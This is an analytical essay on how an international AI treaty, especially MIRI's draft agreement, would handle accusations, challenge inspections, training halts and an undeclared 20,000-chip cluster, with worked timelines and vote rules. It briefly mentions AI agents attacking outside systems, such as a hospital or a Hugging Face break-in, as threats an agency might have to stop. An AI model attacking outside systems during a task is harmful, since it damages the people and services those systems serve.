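*B* can also be negative, as in the last row, when a complaint would harm the accuser's own trade or diplomacy. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a US government panel approved trade restrictions on DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in June 2026, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Commercial interests may lead governments to withhold complaints as well as to make them, and a treaty aimed only at abusive complaints could miss the withheld ones.

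The model treats the state as one actor, but a company might gain 30 while its government paid the 20 for failure. In that case, raising *F* would not discourage the company from lobbying. The treaty could require a government to tell the agency which companies supplied its evidence and whether they compete with the accused. That would help staff decide what to check first, but some companies would stop supplying evidence if they expected the accused to find out.

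### Taking the profit out of a complaint

The treaty could keep a complaint sealed, known only to the director general, a few staff and the accused state, until a preliminary review found reasonable grounds to continue. Until that point, customers and investors would have no case to react to, and officials could not use it in public to argue for export controls. If sealing cut *B* from 30 to 10, the state in the model would file only above 12.5 per cent.

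Sealing complaints would depart from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose Executive Council tells all members about requests for clarification. Secrecy would also make it easier for the director general to suppress a case, and governments with useful intelligence would not know that the agency needed it. The agency could publish the number of sealed complaints and give the governing board a list of any that had stayed sealed for more than ten days.

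Sealing a complaint cannot stop a government from making the same accusation at a press conference, and a treaty should not forbid all public warnings. The American agencies wrote their September accusation partly to tell companies how to detect distillation, which a sealed complaint could not have done. Sealing would also be unsuitable for a complaint about a break-in, because possible victims need to know at once.

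Inspectors from third countries would reduce the risk that secrets reach the accuser. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps nationals of the accuser and the accused off challenge inspection teams. The convention also lets the accuser propose an observer, whom the inspected state can refuse, though the final report records the refusal. An AI treaty might omit the observer, since an expert could learn something valuable from even a brief look at a training system.

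Third-country inspectors may be hard to find, because many of the people who know how to train the largest models work for American or Chinese companies. An inspector from Canada or Singapore might hope to work for one of these companies later, but a five-year secrecy agreement would cover most of the period in which what they learned was useful. At the pace of progress in the earlier example, the same result would take 1/243 as much computation after five years, and many old training secrets would be worth little.

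The treaty could also limit what members do with information from a case. The accuser might get only the answer to its question, such as whether inspectors could explain a site's power use. The treaty could forbid members to use any other information from the inspection in trade policy or to pass it to companies. This limit would matter under MIRI's draft, because information would reach Washington and Beijing.

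A ban on using information from an inspection for commercial gain would be hard to enforce, because the accuser's officials cannot forget what they have read and could claim to have learned it from their own spies. Withholding the information from the accuser works better, but then the accuser cannot check the inspectors' reasoning. Inspectors may also find a danger the accusation did not cover, such as an AI agent attacking a hospital, so the limits on using and sharing information need an exception for urgent threats.

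Penalties should apply only to bad faith, such as forging a document, hiding evidence that clears the accused or leaking a sealed complaint to damage a company. Neither being wrong nor having a company that stood to benefit would count as bad faith. Suppose a failed complaint still costs 20, and a panel adds a penalty of 40 if it finds bad faith. If the panel wrongly finds bad faith in 5 per cent of honest failures, the threshold for filing rises only from 21 to 22 per cent for a state with *B* = 0. If the panel finds bad faith in 60 per cent of failed complaints from a state with *B* = 30, that state's threshold is 13 per cent.

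But bad faith is hard to prove, because the best evidence of what a government believed is in its intelligence files, which it would probably refuse to show. If the panel recognised only 20 per cent of abusive complaints, the threshold for the state with *B* = 30 would fall to about 2 per cent. The penalty is therefore useful mainly as a supplement to measures that reduce the gain.

### Should training stop during the review?

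Stopping a rival's training could be the largest gain from a false complaint. The Business Times reported a rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300 chip in late November. At that price, 50,000 chips cost about $8.6 million a day, so a ten-day halt would waste about $86 million in computing, though older chips would cost less. The rival could resume from a saved copy of the model, but it would have lost ten days relative to its competitors.

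The treaty could let training continue until a preliminary review had found reasonable grounds for the complaint. That would remove most of the accuser's gain from delay. But if the complaint were true, the violation would continue with the agency's knowledge. During a ten-day review, the data centre in the earlier example would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 17 per cent of its 58-day run. If a complaint arrived after day 48, the run would finish before the review. Late complaints may be common, because evidence such as heat images and power readings accumulates during a run.

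A finished model is also much harder to control than an unfinished one. The company could copy it to another country within hours, and no one could reliably recover every copy after a later finding.

The agency should therefore decide case by case whether training must stop during a review. When it receives a complaint, it could order the company to preserve its logs and saved models, then ask in confidence how much of the training run remained. Training could continue if the review would finish well before the run did. Otherwise, or if the company refused to answer, training would have to stop until the review ended. A violator might lie about the time remaining, so inspectors would need to check the answer against power records, and the halt should begin early enough to allow for some error.

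This rule would still hurt an innocent company close to the end of a training run. Members could use a common fund to compensate it for idle chips, which would cover its computing costs but not the customers it lost by releasing its model late. If the accuser had to pay instead, an honest mistake could cost it up to $86 million more, and some governments would keep their suspicions to themselves.

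If AI agents are attacking outside systems, the agency should be able to demand that the company stop them immediately, without waiting for a ten-day review, while letting the company's other work continue. The Hugging Face break-in would have been over before such a review finished, and a company has no legitimate business reason to keep such agents running.

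## How would a drafted AI treaty handle one suspected violation?

The easiest way to judge a treaty's procedure is to follow one case through it, and MIRI's draft is detailed enough to allow this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the cap in the earlier examples, and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored building.

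The draft creates an agency that has a director general and is governed by an Executive Council. The council's first two members are the United States and China. The council can act only if both agree, and either country can veto the agency's decisions.

### What each party can do under the draft

Article XI of the draft treaty lets any member raise a concern about another. The accuser notifies the accused state, the director general and the Executive Council. The accused must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The Executive Council does not have to investigate. If the reply does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council for help, but the council may decide that no further action is needed.

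Under Article X, any member can also request a challenge inspection, apparently without waiting for an explanation. The Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus. The host country then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors.

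No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Negotiators have disagreed over such quotas before. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the dispute between Washington and Moscow over a ban on all nuclear tests came down in early 1963 to the number of inspections allowed each year. The Americans wanted seven and the Soviets offered three, and that summer they settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal. A quota of 20 is higher than either proposal, but if all 1,000 data centres in the earlier example were in one country, an agency that inspected after every false alarm would use up the quota in about five months.

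Whistleblowers and the agency's staff can inform the Executive Council but cannot open a case. An information division collects intelligence from members and analyses it for the council. Whistleblowers can report anonymously to the agency or to any member government, and members must protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum. The staff have more power at declared sites, where they can order a pause if monitoring shows that a model is developing worrying abilities.

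If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violating state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Under Article XII, these include cyberattacks to sabotage a project, seizure of chips and military strikes. They are meant as a last resort, so except in emergencies, a state considering them should first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft does not oblige anyone to refer a finding to the Security Council.

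### A veto over inspections but not over force

Because the draft does not exclude the accused country from the decision, the United States and China can each block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself. A country without a seat on the Executive Council has no such protection unless the United States or China chooses to provide it.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement suggests that the Executive Council could act as a neutral arbitrator in disputes. It could hardly be neutral if one of its two members were accused of a violation. The draft allows for more members later, but under a consensus rule each new member would add another veto.

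A serious argument for this arrangement is that no such treaty would work without both the United States and China, and neither is likely to join if the other and its allies can outvote it. Two governments can also decide faster than thirty-five. Under the draft, each would use its own intelligence services to check the other, so if China refused an inspection, the United States could treat the refusal as evidence and act on it.

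But the draft makes it easier to use force than to inspect. A single state can take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence, and Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is doing so. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and a state on the council could block any criticism of its own action. Under these rules, the United States would need China's consent to inspect a Chinese data centre but not to bomb it. Members promise not to retaliate against "measured" actions or treat them as provocative, but a nuclear-armed government might well break that promise after an attack on its territory.

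The two governments also receive everything the agency learns, because Article X forbids its staff to filter or withhold information from them. This protects both from a biased director general and lets each check the agency's conclusions. Other members have no such right, so they would find it harder to judge a dispute between the two.

The rule also conflicts with two promises elsewhere in Article X. Inspectors are supposed to pass on only what is relevant to the treaty, and the agency is supposed to protect whistleblowers' identities. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a secret cluster to the agency, the report would go to Beijing. The staff could remove the engineer's name, but the details might still reveal who wrote it. Reporting to a foreign government, which the draft permits, would be safer, but that government could then decide what to do with the evidence.

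### Twenty thousand undeclared chips

Suppose a member state is running 20,000 H100s in an undeclared building. The chips would have cost about $625 million at the price above. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the cluster performs 8 × 10^18 and reaches the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take about 29 days. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50 per cent use of the chips, which would cut these times to about 14 hours and 12 days.

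The operator would probably not stop at the limit. Each further day would add about 0.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In a little over four days, the cluster would do as much computation as went into DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025. Inspectors who arrive after the run passes the limit can still prevent most of a long run, so arriving a day sooner still matters.

Inspectors would not have to prove that any training had taken place, because an undeclared cluster of this size is itself a violation. AMC Insights (2026) pointed out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train medical models or cyberweapons, so AI inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. In this case they could start by counting chips, which is much easier.

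The chips alone would draw 14 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They rate satellites as only somewhat useful for finding 1,000 chips and of no use for finding 100. They rate whistleblowers as very useful to international inspectors at every size. The large cluster is therefore easier to find but leaves less time to act. The small one leaves weeks, but it may stay hidden unless someone reports it.

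The table shows how the 20,000-chip case would proceed along five routes. The draft provides for four of them, but not for an automatic threshold. The table assumes that training starts when the first evidence arrives, except in the automatic case, and that the Executive Council approves an inspection immediately.

| Route | Who acts first | Likely evidence | Earliest entry by inspectors | Training done by then |
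|---|---|---|---|---|
| State asks for an inspection at once | Any member | Satellite images, intelligence | 24 hours | 0.7 times the limit |
| State asks for an explanation first | Any member | The same | Day 6 | 4 times the limit |
| Agency initiative | Information division | Chip sales, members' intelligence | 24 hours after it reports to the council | 0.7 times the limit, plus whatever the analysis took |
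| Automatic threshold | Nobody, since the draft has no such trigger | Chips missing from the 90-day register | Up to 91 days | Up to 63 times the limit |
| Insider's report | An engineer or technician | Address, number of chips, photographs | 24 hours after it reaches the council | 0.7 times the limit, plus any time spent checking |

On every route, either the United States or China can stop the case by withholding consent. Inspectors could arrive before the run passes the limit if the site is in a country that neither wants to protect, but China could keep them out of a site on its own territory indefinitely.

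An accuser loses a lot of time by first asking for an explanation. The run passes the limit about an hour before the accused has to acknowledge the question. The draft sets the deadline at five days because AI develops quickly, and says it might have to be shorter still, which it would for a cluster this large.

An automatic threshold could use records that the draft already requires. Members must update their registers of large clusters every 90 days, and the agency tracks new chips from the factory, so it could compare the two and open a case whenever chips were missing. Continuous measurement would be faster, but only at sites the agency knows about. *Verification for International AI Governance* judged that inspectors could verify work in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort, partly by installing special hardware there, but the building in this case would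 have no such hardware.

These deadlines are much shorter than the delays the IAEA has faced with Iran. Iran took about six months to admit inspectors to Natanz after an opposition group exposed the site, and the Board took nearly 15 months to refer Iran to the Security Council after the 2025 finding. In 15 months the cluster could do more than 300 times the permitted training. Governments on the IAEA's Board caused much of its delay. The MIRI draft sets deadlines for the accused state but none for the governments on the Executive Council, which decide the case.

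### How other proposals assign the trigger

A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same inspection rules but a different Executive Council. The council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected by the treaty's members. A challenge inspection needs a majority of the council, or eight votes. To block an inspection of itself, China would need seven other members to vote no or abstain. Abstentions would favour the accused, as in the test-ban treaty. No single government could stop a case, which might make the United States and China less willing to sign.

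Most proposals give more attention to what a treaty should limit than to who should open a case. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent proposals under headings that include risk thresholds, auditing, verification and incentives, but it has no heading for bringing a case against a state.

The proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let government AI safety institutes trigger a pause. If a model exceeded a threshold of training computation and the institutes were not convinced that it did not pose an unacceptable risk, states would have to make sure that its development stopped. People who have tested the model would therefore make the first decision. However, an institute may be able to examine closely only models developed in its own country, so the decision about an American model might fall to the American institute. The provision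 on pauses does not specify who would act if a government let the work continue. It would also miss the 20,000 chips, because nobody can audit a model without knowing that it exists.

Scholefield and colleagues also describe a framework convention that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposed in 2024. The convention would leave the riskiest permitted work to an international laboratory and prohibit anything with an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safeguards existed. Framework conventions usually set general aims and leave the details to later agreements, which could set rules on who may open a case.

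Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty for a global compute cap would set the first limit much lower, at 10^21 FLOP, and have its members meet at least once a year to review it. The 20,000 chips would pass that limit in about two minutes. No procedure could stop them in time, so enforcement would depend on finding clusters before anyone used them.

Other proposals focus on supplying evidence. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside leading AI companies, with access to messages, code and computing records. An inspector might find a reference to the secret building, unless another company or the military was running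 it.

An article in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical secretariat, run jointly by the United States and China, whose staff would have more initiative. They would compare companies' records with chip inventories and request managed access when something looked wrong. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly called for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Agreeing on these before a case arises would leave less to argue about during a training run.

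### A tiered design

Under the MIRI draft, the same two governments make nearly every decision. A treaty could instead let many people start a confidential inquiry and require more evidence and agreement for each later step. The version below assumes a governing board of 35 states on which neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

| Step | Who can start it | What it requires | Deadline | How it can be stopped |
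|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential inquiry | Any member state, the director general, the chief inspector, an expert panel acting on an insider's report, five accredited outside bodies together, or a mismatch in chip records | Reasonable grounds | Records preserved and undeclared chips switched off in 24 hours; explanation in 48 | The staff close it if the explanation holds up |
| Inspection | The accusing state or the director general | Two independent signals, or no adequate explanation | Board votes within 24 hours; entry within another 24 | It fails to win a majority of votes cast |
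| Finding | The director general's report | Proof of a violation, or a refused inspection | Board votes within 14 days | It fails to win two-thirds of votes cast |
| Referral to the Security Council | The governing board only | A finding | Board votes within 7 days | It fails to win two-thirds of votes cast |

The first step requires no vote because it should do little harm to an innocent state. The inquiry would stay sealed, which would limit what a commercial rival could gain from it. The order to switch off chips would apply only to undeclared clusters, so a government that truthfully denies having one would lose nothing by accepting the order. Stopping a declared training run, by contrast, could cost an honest company millions of dollars a day.

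Because the second step counts only votes cast, governments cannot block an inspection by abstaining. In the earlier example, with 15 votes in favour, 10 against and 10 abstentions, the inspection would go ahead. The deadline also prevents the board from leaving a case undecided while the training continues.

If a state refused an inspection, the only finding that could follow is that it had refused. Members would vote separately on referral, so those who want more time for diplomacy would not have to oppose an accurate finding. But they would have to vote against referral openly and within a week, rather than leave it off the agenda. In an emergency, the director general could send the facts to the Security Council without waiting for a finding, as the IAEA's Statute allows.

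The United States and China would dislike losing their veto over inspections. They would lose less than it seems, because no agency can force its way into a nuclear power's data centre. Under the tiered design, either could still refuse entry, but it would have to do so in front of 34 other governments and would be breaking the treaty. Each may object for that reason. If so, negotiators could let both keep a veto over findings and referrals in return for giving it up at the first two steps, since their Security Council vetoes already protect them from sanctions.

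### The same chips under the tiered design

Suppose the agency thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an industrial site hides a large cluster. A satellite then records a heat pattern that is 20 times more likely if the cluster is there than if it is not, which raises the chance to 17 per cent, enough for a confidential inquiry. If a technician at the site independently gives an account that is ten times more likely if the cluster is there, the chance rises to 67 per cent, and the board has good reason to approve an inspection.

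If the satellite image is the only evidence, the director general opens an inquiry at hour 0. If the state switches off the chips at hour 24 as ordered, the training run stops at about 70 per cent of the limit. If it ignores the order, its explanation is due at hour 48, the board votes by hour 72 and inspectors arrive by hour 96. By then the cluster has done 2.8 times the permitted training. If the technician's report is also available from the start, the board can vote on the first day and inspectors can enter by hour 48, when the cluster has done 1.4 times the permitted training.

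The MIRI draft could be faster if the site were in a third country and both Executive Council members agreed at once, because inspectors could then arrive in 24 hours. The tiered design has the advantage when the site is in the United States or China, or when one of them is protecting the host. If the host refused entry at hour 96, the board would vote on a finding by day 18 and on a referral by day 25. The cluster could do 17 times the permitted training in that time, and a permanent member could still veto sanctions. But other governments would have a formal finding and could stop selling chips to the host.

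The site might also be a cryptocurrency mine, which can look much like an AI data centre from above. The government could then send photographs and electricity bills within 48 hours and invite the agency to visit. If the explanation held up, the staff would close the inquiry without the mine's customers or the government's rivals learning of it.

Satellites would probably miss the smaller cluster of 1,000 chips, so that case might depend on an insider's report. If the agency took the full ten days suggested earlier to examine the report, and inspectors arrived four days later, the training run would have reached about half the limit. The 20,000-chip cluster could do nearly ten times the permitted training in the same 14 days. The staff should therefore sort insiders' reports by suspected cluster size on the day they arrive, and check any that involve 10,000 chips or more within 24 hours.

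This timetable requires a team of inspectors ready to travel at any time. AMC Insights put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. An agency could train lower-paid staff to count chips and seal equipment, and send a few highly paid specialists to read the training logs.

Even a prompt inspection might not recover the model. The 20,000 chips would fill about 2,500 servers, which the operator could hardly remove in two days while satellites monitored the building, so inspectors would probably find the cluster and prove the violation. But the operator could send a copy of the model abroad over the internet before the inspectors arrived.
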